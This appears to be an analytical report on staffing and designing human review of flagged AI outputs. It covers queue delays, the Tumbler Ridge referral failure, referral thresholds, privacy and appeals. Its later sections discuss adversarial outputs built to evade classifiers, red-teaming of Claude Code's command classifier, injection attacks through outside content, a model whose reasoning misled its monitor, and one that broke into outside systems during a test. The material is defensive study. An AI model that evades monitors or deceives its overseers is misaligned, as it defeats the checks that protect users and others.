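| Utilisation | One reviewer, 5-minute reviews | Five specialists, 30-minute cases |
|---|---|---|
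| 80% | 20 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 90% | 45 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 35 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 99% | 8 hours 15 minutes | 9 hours 45 minutes |

A large team with one shared queue can be kept busy much more of the time, because somebody is nearly always about to finish a review. With about 382 people on duty around the clock, the team in the running example would be busy 99% of the time, and the average flag would wait only about a minute. A company's small specialist teams therefore need the most spare capacity relative to their size, and they also handle its most dangerous cases.

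The main risk for a large team is a surge, when many flags arrive together because of a news event or a new trick spreading among users. If flags rise by 20% for a week, a team with capacity for 110,000 reviews a day ends the week with about 145,000 outputs waiting and needs more than four months to clear them. A team with capacity for 120,000 ends the week with about 75,000 waiting and clears them in a week. The second team has 104 more reviewers and costs $25,000 more a day.

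Whether the delay is acceptable depends on what happens to the account in the meantime. A week's delay does little harm if the classifier has already blocked the answer and the user has moved on, but if the user is still getting help with a fraud, each day adds victims.

### How much staffing would have reduced hate speech on Twitter

The 0.29% base rate for hate speech comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, an audit of Twitter. The researchers took tweets from one day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought the company, and had three native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets under Twitter's own policy.

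Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. After the researchers accounted for other features of the tweet and its author, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hate speech, the difference was close to zero. Hateful tweets that called for violence weren't significantly more likely to have disappeared than other hateful tweets.

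The researchers then asked whether the cause was poor detection or too few staff. They tested widely used classifiers, and no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages. Many false alarms were tweets that were merely rude. GPT-5.1, a leading language model when they tested it, achieved high recall only with very low precision.

The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Moderators who read only those tweets would find roughly one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 if they read at random. This supports the second prediction from the crowd studies, that a weak classifier is more useful as a prior than as a verdict. It also suggests that the running example is optimistic for a policy as hard to apply as hate speech, since the example's classifier catches 90% of violations by flagging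 only 1.1% of outputs.

To estimate the effect of staffing, the researchers simulated moderators reading tweets in order of a combined score for hatefulness and early engagement, meaning likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. The number of tweets they could read was:

Tweets read per day = moderators × tweets per hour × hours ÷ reviewers per tweet

If moderators review 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and each tweet needs three reviewers, each moderator adds capacity for about 267 tweets a day. The researchers took the number of moderators from the company's October 2023 filing and assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. At that staffing level, moderation prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate, measured by engagement and averaged over six languages. The share was meaningful in English, French and German, but almost zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

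| Goal, all eight languages | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators needed | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

For English alone, preventing 80% of exposure with three reviewers per tweet would cost about 1.3% of revenue. Preventing exposure costs less than finding the hateful tweets because 11% of them received 80% of the engagement, and two-thirds received none in the first ten minutes. An AI company can't save money this way on private chats, which usually have one reader, so the last two rows are the closer comparison.

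The researchers call their costs an upper bound because most platforms use fewer than three reviewers per tweet. But the costs include only wages, and the researchers assume that moderators remove every hateful tweet they read before anyone else sees it. If half of a tweet's audience saw it before a moderator did, the 24.5% would fall to about 12%. If each moderator recognised 80% of hateful tweets and the majority of three decided, it would fall to about 22% even without delay.

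The language results also affect queues, because a moderator who reads only German can't review Arabic. A company with reviewers in 20 languages has 20 smaller teams, and each needs its own spare capacity.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

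In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company had handled a flagged account (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon*). An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the case to the police. According to the letter, OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its threshold for a referral required.

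The reviewers may not all have agreed. About a dozen employees looked at the account and some recommended telling the police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Leadership overruled them because the conversations did not meet a "higher threshold". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in April.

The classifier flagged this account, people recognised the violation, and OpenAI banned the user eight months before the attack, so the case would count as a violation caught under the measures used so far. A better classifier or a shorter queue would have changed nothing, and more reviewers probably wouldn't have helped, since a dozen had already seen the case. The failure was in the rule for referrals, or in how leadership applied it.

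Detection did fail for the attacker's second account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who come back, but it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary doesn't say what the attacker did with it. She promised better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds the automated systems use.

To fix the first kind of failure, an operator has to rewrite the rule and apply the new version to old cases. It can reduce the second kind by matching accounts better, and measure progress by testing how many known returning users the system finds.

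OpenAI began changing its rule some months before the letter. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for reviewers to see a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account today. This is weak evidence that the new rule is good, because almost any looser rule could catch one case whose outcome is already known. It would help to know how many other accounts from 2025 OpenAI would have referred to the police under the new rule. Nobody can say whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

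Other cases may fail for lack of staff. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that is responsible for millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI's letter and its April statement on violence don't mention the size of the team or how long a flagged case waits. Fifty people could do 4,800 five-minute reviews a day, so a million flagged conversations would take them about seven months. If the Pulitzer Center account is right, some users in OpenAI's queue could act before anyone reads what they wrote, and a better referral rule would not help in those cases.

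### More than two outcomes

A reviewer at an AI company can usually choose among several steps. OpenAI lists warnings, limits on sharing content, account restrictions and account termination. According to heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, reviewers could already ban accounts themselves before the shooting, and the most serious cases could go to the police.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI announced milder steps in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Ending a conversation doesn't depend on the review queue, so it can happen even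 if the team is behind.

Each step needs its own threshold. Suppose a warning costs an innocent user $2 in annoyance, a pause $20, a ban $200 and a ban with a police referral $2,000. If the user really is dangerous, suppose these steps prevent 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% of the harm. Moving up a step is worthwhile when:

*p* × extra harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × extra cost to an innocent user

Suppose a dangerous user would do $10,000 of harm. Adding a referral to a ban prevents another $1,500 of that harm if the user is dangerous, and costs the user another $1,800 if they are innocent. The referral is therefore worthwhile when *p*, the probability that the user is dangerous, is above 1,800 / (1,800 + 1,500), or about 55%.

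| Step | Threshold if the harm is $10,000 | Threshold if the harm is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Pause | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| Ban | 5.7% | 0.06% |
| Ban and police referral | 55% | 1.2% |

The certainty required for a referral should fall steeply as the possible harm grows. "Credible and imminent" mostly describes how likely an attack is and how soon it could happen. A rule that requires the same certainty for a fist fight and a school shooting will be too loose for the fight or too strict for the shooting. OpenAI's investigators now assess the overall level of risk using structured criteria, which could include severity.

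The calculation shouldn't set the rule alone, though. Nearly 99 of every 100 people referred at a probability of 1.2% would be innocent. Their cases would also add to the workload of the police, who have limited staff too. The $2,000 doesn't include police time or the loss of trust among users who hear about the referrals.

The assumed benefits are also guesses. A ban may not stop a determined user, who can open a second account or switch to another company's model, and the operator can no longer see what that user is doing. If a ban prevented only 60% of a $10,000 harm, the threshold for a ban would rise from 5.7% to 15%, and the threshold for a referral would fall from 55% to 34%.

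With several outcomes available, a reviewer can also recognise a violation correctly but choose the wrong step, an error that the crowd studies couldn't measure. The operator should record the verdict, the reviewer's recommended step and the final decision separately. If managers often overrule recommendations to call the police, the operator can then examine those cases before something goes wrong.

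### Referrals to the police

From July to September 2026, OpenAI reported more than 200 cases to the police or other authorities, about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also didn't say which countries the cases were in, how many led to arrests, or how many conversations they came from. We therefore can't tell from this number whether the new rule finds more people who are dangerous or just refers more who are harmless.

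OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. In one, police in Brazil arrested a farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag. His lawyer says he is not guilty.

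If those dates are right, the arrest was around 20 June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. The case also shows how hard it is to judge a referral, because an arrest before any attack could mean that OpenAI prevented a murder or that it reported a man who would never have hurt anyone. The lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the investigators had less context than OpenAI's own reviewers.

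Rijo reports that OpenAI will publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but OpenAI hasn't said which figures it will include. The most useful would be the number of accounts reviewed for violence, the share referred, the time from flag to referral, and what the police concluded, though OpenAI can include the police's conclusions only if the police report back.

OpenAI reports child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which reviews the reports before passing them on to the police. In cases of violence, OpenAI's own staff may be the last people to judge a case before the police receive it.

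### The cost of reading private conversations

People tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend. A former reviewer in the Pulitzer Center's story compared the work to reading people's diaries. In the running example, reviewers open 99,900 harmless conversations a day, or about 36 million a year, and the earlier estimates do not account for this loss of privacy.

The operator can add the privacy harm of reading a conversation to the cost of a review. In the fraud example, the review band for a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity ran from about 1.5% to 12%. If reading an innocent person's conversation counts as a $5 harm, the band shrinks to between 2.7% and 7.9%. The operator then clears more of the weakest suspicions unread and blocks more of the stronger ones automatically. Blocking without review protects privacy, but more answers are wrongly blocked.

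Privacy also affects what reviewers do with what they find. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. The chatbot directs those users to helplines instead. A police visit could also endanger someone in crisis, and users who expected one might stop asking for help.

People also read conversations to improve models. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts for this purpose, and that some of the prompts contain sensitive personal information. Users who learn that strangers read their chats may not distinguish this work from safety review. An operator that wants users to accept safety review should probably keep it separate, with its own staff and access rules.

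It could also show reviewers only the flagged passage at first, and the rest of the account only if they give a reason. This would protect the many users whose flags are obvious mistakes, but reviewers would miss some violations visible only across several conversations.

### What appeals reveal about mistakes

An appeal from a banned user gives the operator a chance to recheck its decision. OpenAI accepts appeals by email and reverses its action if the appeal succeeds, but its description of the process doesn't include how often that happens. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users of a decision and the reasons for it, and users who don't know about a decision can't appeal it.

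Appeals are an unreliable measure of error. In the running example, a single reviewer's decisions lead to about 1,220 bans a day, of which 500 are wrongful. Suppose 20% of wrongly banned users and 5% of rightly banned users appeal. The operator gets 136 appeals, 100 of them justified. If the staff judging these appeals have the same 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, they restore 95 innocent users and about seven guilty ones.

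The operator has then reversed 102 of 1,220 bans, or 8%, and 75% of the bans that users appealed. The true share of wrongful bans is 41%. The first figure is far too low because most wrongly banned users never appeal, and the second is far too high because the users who appeal aren't typical of everyone banned.

A random sample of bans gives a better estimate of the share that are wrongful than appeals do. If specialists re-examined 400 randomly chosen bans a month, whether or not the users had appealed, the operator would know that share to within about five percentage points, plus any error by the specialists. Appeals are still useful for finding out why mistakes happen, since users can explain what the reviewer couldn't see. If 30 nurses appeal bans in one month for asking about overdoses, the operator should restore their accounts and also fix the policy or the classifier.

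Appeals also reveal only wrongful bans, because users whom the operator should have banned but didn't have nothing to appeal. Reports from users can reveal some of these misses, but only if somebody reads them. In September 2025, researchers from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and sent OpenAI 20 harmful ChatGPT responses through its reporting form. They got no reply to 19 of the reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Someone may have read the reports without answering, but a user who gets no reply is unlikely to send another.

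### What the law requires

The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the EU's Digital Services Act allows up to 6%. The Twitter researchers calculate that the staff needed to prevent 80% of exposure to hate in English would cost 1.3% of revenue. Because this is far below the British maximum, they argue that the fines are already high enough to make moderation the rational choice.

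That holds only if a company expects to be fined. If the chance of a maximum British fine were 10% a year, the expected fine would be 1% of revenue, less than the 1.3% that moderation would cost. Enforcement has also focused on procedure so far. The first fine under the EU law, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaking transparency rules. Under an earlier German law that required platforms to remove illegal posts, hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages. The researchers suggest this may be because German regulators fined companies for failures in reporting and procedure rather than for leaving illegal posts up.

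The British and EU laws apply mainly to services where users see each other's content or search the web, so they fit shared chats and public images better than private chatbot answers. OpenAI publishes information on how it complies with the British law and similar laws in Australia and Brazil.

O'Leary's letter treats calling the police as OpenAI's own decision under its own threshold. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that store users' content to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Suspicion is a much lower threshold than credible and imminent planning. It isn't settled whether private chatbot conversations count as stored content under that article, but an operator with European users would be wise to write its referral rule as if they did.

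## Allowing for outputs designed to escape detection

Some users of AI models try to get harmful help in a form that the checks will pass, whereas nobody writes a medical abstract to mislead the volunteers who screen it. An *adversarial item* is an output whose author shaped it, or the exchange behind it, to look harmless to the checks. The author can be the user or the model. In a test that Anthropic reported in 2026, a model's written reasoning misled the monitor reading it.

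### Assumptions that stop holding

The crowd studies mostly treat errors as random. *CrowdScreen*, for example, assumes that a worker has the same chance of error on every item. An adversary looks for items that the checks get wrong and produces more of them. A process that misses 10% of violations in tests could therefore miss several times that share when outputs are written to evade it.

The share of violations at a given score also changes over time. If 2 in 100 outputs with a certain score used to be violations, that share rises once people learn what kind of output gets that score. The boundaries of the review band are then wrong, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

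The crowd results also depend on people correcting the classifier's mistakes, which works only if the two err on different items. An output made to look like homework may get past both the classifier and a reviewer, and a panel of reviewers won't catch it if they all make the same mistake.

Finally, the crowd studies start with a pool of papers that stays the same whatever the screening rules are. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who know how likely an audit is for each kind of claim they could make. In their model, a false claim is worth:

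Payment − audit probability × penalty

Suppose a false claim pays 10 and the penalty for being caught is 40. If the auditor checks 30% of housing claims and 10% of disability claims, a false housing claim loses 2 on average and a false disability claim gains 6, so cheaters switch to disability claims. Similarly, if an operator reviews one policy area heavily and another lightly, outputs designed to escape detection could shift to the lightly reviewed area.

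Das and colleagues assume that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so the certainty of an audit would deter anyone. A ban may not be that large a penalty, since a user who can easily open another account loses little. The operator would then have to catch a much larger share of violations to deter such users.

### What an average recall hides

Suppose that 5% of the imaginary operator's 10,000 daily violations come from people who adapt to its checks. The classifier catches 60% of these and 90% of the others. Its total recall is:

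0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%

This is only 1.5 percentage points lower than before. A difference that small could easily arise by chance if the operator tested the classifier on 1,000 known violations in the same mix. To see the problem, the operator would have to count the 50 adaptive violations separately, where the classifier would catch about 30 instead of 45.

Each day the classifier misses 950 ordinary violations and 200 adaptive ones. People who design outputs to escape detection probably want something more dangerous than spam. If an ordinary miss costs $50 and an adaptive one costs $5,000, the ordinary misses cost $47,500 a day and the adaptive ones cost $1 million.

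The gap widens if the same outputs also fool the reviewers. If reviewers recognize 80% of the ordinary violations they see and 50% of the adaptive ones, the whole process catches 72% of the ordinary violations and 30% of the adaptive ones. The average is still 69.9%, close to the original 72%.

Bans can make the problem worse even if no user learns anything new. Suppose 1,000 accounts each produce one violation a day, 50 of them are adaptive, and the operator bans every account it catches. If no new accounts join, about 21 ordinary accounts and 17 adaptive ones remain after three days. The adaptive share rises from 5% to 45%, and the recall the operator measured on the first day is far higher than its recall on the remaining accounts.

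An operator can track the lowest recall among known groups of violations, as well as the average. The lowest recall is a better guide to serious harm than the average, but it is still optimistic because the test set can't include evasion methods that nobody has discovered.

### Deceptive advertisements at Google

*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google screened for adversarial advertisements, such as those involving counterfeit goods, phishing or false medical claims. Nearly all of the company's millions of advertisers were honest.

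Google's automated models blocked or allowed an ad when they were confident, and trained experts reviewed some of the rest. For the hardest categories, a coarse model with high recall first removed ads that were clearly fine, and more precise models then checked the rest for each kind of abuse. Google tried cheap crowd workers in a pilot, but their labels weren't good enough for production. This is fairly direct evidence that the labour savings in the crowd studies don't apply to adversarial items.

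The experts' time had to serve several purposes, such as deciding hard cases, training the models, spotting new trends and measuring performance. Google divided the ads in each language into new ads, recently blocked ads and all others, then grouped them by score. It sent experts some ads from every group, but more from the most important groups, and favored ads that many people had seen. Compared with drawing a separate sample for each purpose, this raised the experts' effective impact by 50% and cut the time needed to produce unbiased performance figures to about a tenth.

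Sculley and colleagues also found that the same score could mean something different after they retrained a model. They therefore recalibrated each new version so that its scores were probabilities, and released it only if it passed tests of precision and recall. They monitored the distributions of inputs, scores and decisions for sudden changes. They saved a copy of each ad as it looked when the expert judged it, because the advertiser could change the ad later. An AI company needs a similar record of the whole conversation and the policy in force at the time.

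Sculley and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by the experts. More senior experts judged a sample of each reviewer's ads again, and an independent group of senior experts checked those results. But Sculley and colleagues rescaled their published precision and recall figures to protect sensitive data, so outsiders can't tell how many deceptive ads the system missed.

### Bank fraud with a limited team

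Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, studied how to divide fraud alerts among nine analysts with limited time. They used a million synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. One model raised alerts. Another used past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst was to judge a given alert correctly. A program then divided each batch of alerts among the analysts and a classifier, keeping the expected cost of errors low without exceeding anyone's capacity.

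The table shows one of six test settings. A missed fraud counts as a loss of 1, and wrongly rejecting an honest applicant counts as a loss of 0.057, so a miss is about 17.5 times as bad.

| Who decides the alerts | Cost of errors per 100 alerts |
|---|---|
| Nobody (reject them all) | 4.79 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned at random | 4.0 |
| Analysts and classifier, assigned by the method | 3.4 |

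Across all settings, the method reduced the penalty for errors by an average of 8.4%. It was no better than random assignment in the setting with few alerts and a very low penalty for false alarms.

The analysts were simulated. *FiFAR* (2023), which introduces a related dataset with 50 simulated analysts, reports that no public dataset of this kind existed for fraud review. The applications changed over time, but no fraudster in the data reacted to the analysts' decisions, so the 8.4% is weak evidence about an adaptive opponent.

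Two of Alves and colleagues' design choices are still useful against outputs designed to escape detection. They trained the classifier on all the alerts, including those that people would normally handle, because a classifier that neglects hard cases does badly when analysts are unavailable. They also suggest regularly giving each analyst some random cases. Otherwise the best analysts get the hardest work and look worse than they are, and the company may not notice that someone's judgement has changed.

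*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud review for Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. If no analyst has refused it by then, the payment goes through and the bank can't reverse it. In 2025, Brazil's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the contested money that banks had accepted as fraud losses.

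Under one fixed rule for raising alerts, 52% of the alerts expired unread. Matching analysts' shifts to when alerts arrived cut this to 2% with the same total hours. A fixed threshold did better than a rule that took the queue into account, but halving the team removed that advantage. These figures depend on assumptions about how fraud rings operate, some of which have no public source.

An AI operator that clears flags when reviewers run out of time has the same weakness as the payment system. Its recall falls whenever the queue is full, which may be when many people are trying a new way to escape detection. For severe categories, holding the answer until someone reads it would be safer.

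### When the correct labels arrive late

Operators usually find out late that a classifier has stopped working. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days before a bank learns whether a transaction was fraudulent. Investigators also have time to confirm only some cases, as *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) points out, and a bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. AI companies have similar delays. In August 2026, Anthropic found an incident from January, missed by an earlier search, in which one of its models had broken into outside systems during a test.

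Monitoring the scores doesn't solve this, because without labels an operator can detect only changes in what the outputs look like, and adversarial outputs are meant to look ordinary.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that scores and old labels alone can't guarantee today's error rate. Whatever they show, everything the classifier clears today could be harmless, or all of it could be fraud. To rule out the second possibility, the operator has to assume a limit on how fast the error rate can change.

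Deng's method lets a classifier decide without review only if:

Upper estimate of past errors + assumed rate of change × average age of labels ≤ permitted error rate

In one dataset of online payments, the limit on the share of fraud among approved payments was 2%. If the labels are 15 days old on average and the true share could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, 0.75 points must be subtracted from that limit to allow for the age of the labels. Deng's method could automate 84.4% of decisions without this allowance, but only 5.4% with it.

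The effect varied a lot between datasets. In a synthetic set of bank applications, automation stayed at about 99% even with a larger allowance. In a set of Bitcoin transactions, delaying the labels by seven time periods cut automation from 75.3% to 42.4%. Deng simulated both the delays and the random checks that supplied the labels, and no fraudster reacted to the method.

Labelling new cases quickly and retraining on them doesn't always help. In the experiments in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), shorter label delays improved results on some data streams, but removing the delay made results much worse on another. Perhaps the system was retraining in response to changes that didn't last.

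Fast relabelling can also copy reviewers' mistakes into the classifier. In the example above, the classifier flags 300 adaptive violations a day and the reviewers dismiss 150 of them. If those verdicts go straight into the training data, the classifier learns to clear the kinds of violations the reviewers missed. An operator would do better to have specialists check a sample of the verdicts first, even if this takes an extra day or two. The operator should also test the new classifier on outputs more recent than its training data. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites research showing that tests which ignore the order of events make a classifier look better than it is.

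### Outside attacks on the auto mode classifier

For two weeks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, red-teamed the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code. Its testers inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, such as whether a code repository is public.

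Apollo tested the new version on a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. If the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would still miss 60 of those and about 18 others, or about 78 in total. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

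The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it received. But Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

The real miss rate could be higher or lower. Most dangerous commands in normal use are probably easier to recognise than Apollo's attacks. Yet Anthropic's earlier, smaller test on real sessions gave a miss rate of 17%, so the result of a deliberately hard test isn't a reliable upper limit. A determined attacker could also spend more than two weeks on the problem and would keep adapting after each fix.

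Another outside evaluation shows why adaptation matters. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks, ten times each, that used outside content to try to take control of the agent. None succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But the company had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Only 0.09% of them succeeded against the newer models even without auto mode, so the test provides very little evidence of how much the classifier adds. Attacks developed against the current system would be a harder test.

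### Random review and changing thresholds

If reviewers always read flagged outputs in the same order, an attacker who knows the order can choose outputs that reviewers are unlikely to reach. Suppose reviewers can read half of the flagged outputs, which are divided equally between fraud and malware. An undetected fraud does $150 of harm and undetected malware does $100. If the reviewers always read fraud first, the attacker chooses malware and does $100 of harm each time. If they read a random half of each, the attacker chooses fraud and does $75 of harm on average. If they read 60% of the fraud and 40% of the malware, either choice does $60 of harm on average.

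Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, tested this idea against simulated attackers who knew the defender's policy and could see which alerts the defender had investigated. In one setting, the defender of a computer network could investigate 1,000 alerts every half-hour, while normal activity alone produced about 92,000. Following the detection software's fixed priorities gave the worst results. Spreading investigations evenly over the types of alert worked much better, and a random policy optimised against the attacker was about 50% better than that.

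The optimised policy typically beat the alternatives by at least 25% on credit card fraud. But against an attacker who just went for the most valuable frauds, one older method did 8% to 13% better. An operator that randomises its reviews therefore gives up some efficiency against simple attackers to limit its losses to sophisticated ones.

Randomly reviewing outputs at every score would also find some violations that the classifier clears, but not many. If the operator spent 5% of its reviews, about 5,400 a day, on randomly chosen cleared outputs, an adaptive violation would reach a reviewer about once every nine days. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 50% would recognise one about every 18 days. A single discovery could still be valuable if it revealed a method many people were using.

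Keeping thresholds secret makes it harder for users to know what will pass, but they can learn something from every block they see. Tong and colleagues' policy doesn't depend on secrecy, because it is designed for an attacker who knows the probabilities and is uncertain only about what the defender will investigate next.

Changing the threshold at random works in a similar way. Earlier, the operator could choose between a threshold that caught 90% of violations and produced 108,900 flags a day, and a second that caught 70% and produced about 17,000. If it chose between them at random for each output, it would get about 63,000 flags a day and need 656 reviewers. A violation that only the first threshold catches would have a 50% chance of being flagged, and five such violations would have a 3% chance of all getting through.

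The operator would catch more by always using the more sensitive threshold, so changing thresholds makes sense only when it can't do that. It should also randomise only what it sends to reviewers, because users would reasonably object if the same harmless question was answered in the morning and blocked in the afternoon.

### Judging accounts instead of single outputs

Someone who adapts to escape detection usually has to try more than once, which leaves a pattern even when each output looks innocent. Suppose every account produces 20 outputs a day, and the operator reviews accounts that get at least three flags in a day. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs at random, 0.1% of harmless accounts reach three flags. With 500,000 accounts, that is about 500 a day, which 31 reviewers could review at half an hour each.

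If an adaptive account produces ten violations a day and the classifier flags each with 60% probability, the account reaches three flags on nearly 99% of days. Account-level review could therefore make up for most of the recall that the classifier loses on single outputs.

The calculation again assumes that errors are random. If the classifier flags everything from 60% of the adaptive accounts and nothing from the rest, account-level recall stays at 60%. False alarms cluster as well. A toxicologist whose harmless questions trigger the classifier 30% of the time would reach three flags on 96% of days, almost as often as the attacker. The reviewer therefore has to judge what the account is doing rather than rely on the number of flags. The rule also misses anyone who commits a single serious violation and leaves.

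Other fields have used account-level review for years. ClickZ's *Google Removed 134 Million 'Bad' Ads in 2011* reports that Google suspended 824,000 advertiser accounts that year, up from 248,000 in 2010. According to the @Scale engineering conference's summary of a talk by Daniel Greenia, Google had trained analysts review the suspicious accounts that its classifier couldn't resolve. There were too many to review them all, so Google ranked them by how much legitimate and fraudulent money was at stake, taking into account both wrongful suspensions and missed fraud.

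Computer security teams do something similar when they add up the risk signals for each user or machine and alert an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reports large reductions in alerts, but the figures come from operational documents, and few peer-reviewed evaluations of commercial systems exist. A reduction in alerts also doesn't show how many attacks the analysts still catch.

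Sometimes even a single account is too small a unit to review. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* looks for groups through what their members have in common, because each member may give only a weak signal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) organises its cases, which run from December 2025 to August 2026, by the person or group responsible. It reports that sophisticated actors continuously test the company's safeguards. Reviewing whole accounts and groups probably helps most against such actors, but it requires investigators who can spend hours on one case and lets them see more private conversation.

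### Do people catch what classifiers miss?

One argument for keeping human reviewers is that they can recognise a new kind of abuse before any classifier has seen an example. Google's experience supports this. Sculley and colleagues gave their experts a search tool for exploring ads, and when the experts found a new trend, a few dozen labelled examples were often enough to start a new model. The experts could also write their own detection rules, which Google could put into use within minutes of discovering an attack. The researchers, who had a background in machine learning, were surprised by how precise these rules were.

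The rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's overall impact. That figure may understate their value, since a rule that stops a new attack on its first day prevents harm that would otherwise continue until the classifier was retrained. But it suggests that people did little of the routine detection. The experts' knowledge also went out of date, and Google removed rules once they stopped working.

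The evidence against the argument is that the Claude Code testers stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands the classifier allowed. But they were busy with another task, whereas Google's experts were looking for abuse and had tools for finding it.

Human judgement therefore seems most useful against new methods when people have time to investigate. A reviewer who must decide on a flag every five minutes can't easily notice that 40 accounts are behaving alike, and never sees the outputs that the classifier cleared. An operator with 1,134 reviewers could take 20 of them off the queue to look for new patterns and lose less than 2% of its daily reviews.

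### The first two predictions under attack

The first prediction was that a mix of classifiers and people costs less than people alone at the same loss. The mix is still far cheaper. Having people read all 10 million outputs would cost $25 million a day, compared with about $272,000 for reading only the flagged ones. If reviewers kept the same sensitivity, they would catch 860 more violations, at nearly $29,000 each. They would probably catch fewer, because people miss a larger share of violations when violations are so rare.

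However, the savings no longer come at the same loss. Reviewers who read everything would catch half of the 500 adaptive violations, or 250, while the mix catches 150. The classifier clears 200 adaptive violations, and reviewers can't correct those misses because they never see them. An operator can expect the predicted savings on ordinary violations, but it needs a separate budget for investigating people who adapt.

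The second prediction was that a weak classifier is more useful as a prior than as a verdict. Relying on its verdicts is riskier when outputs are designed to evade it, but using its score as a prior can mislead too. Suppose a violating output designed this way gets a score of 0.1%, and a user's report brings it to a reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If the reviewer calls it a violation, the odds rise by a factor of 16 (0.8 / 0.05), but the combined probability is still only 1.6%. Given the costs assumed earlier for fraud, the operator should block only above 3.8%, so it would clear a violation that the reviewer had correctly recognised.

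An operator can avoid this by giving the score less weight when it has reason to think somebody is trying to lower it. If the account's history suggests a 5% chance of a violation, for example, the same verdict raises the probability to about 46%, and the operator blocks the output. The classifier's score can still help decide what reviewers read first, but a low score shouldn't override a reviewer's finding that something is wrong.

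## Checking what was never sent to review

A review queue contains only what the classifier flagged, so it can't show what the classifier missed. In the running example, reviewers would see the same 9,000 violations in the queue whether the classifier had caught 90% of 10,000 a day or half of 18,000.

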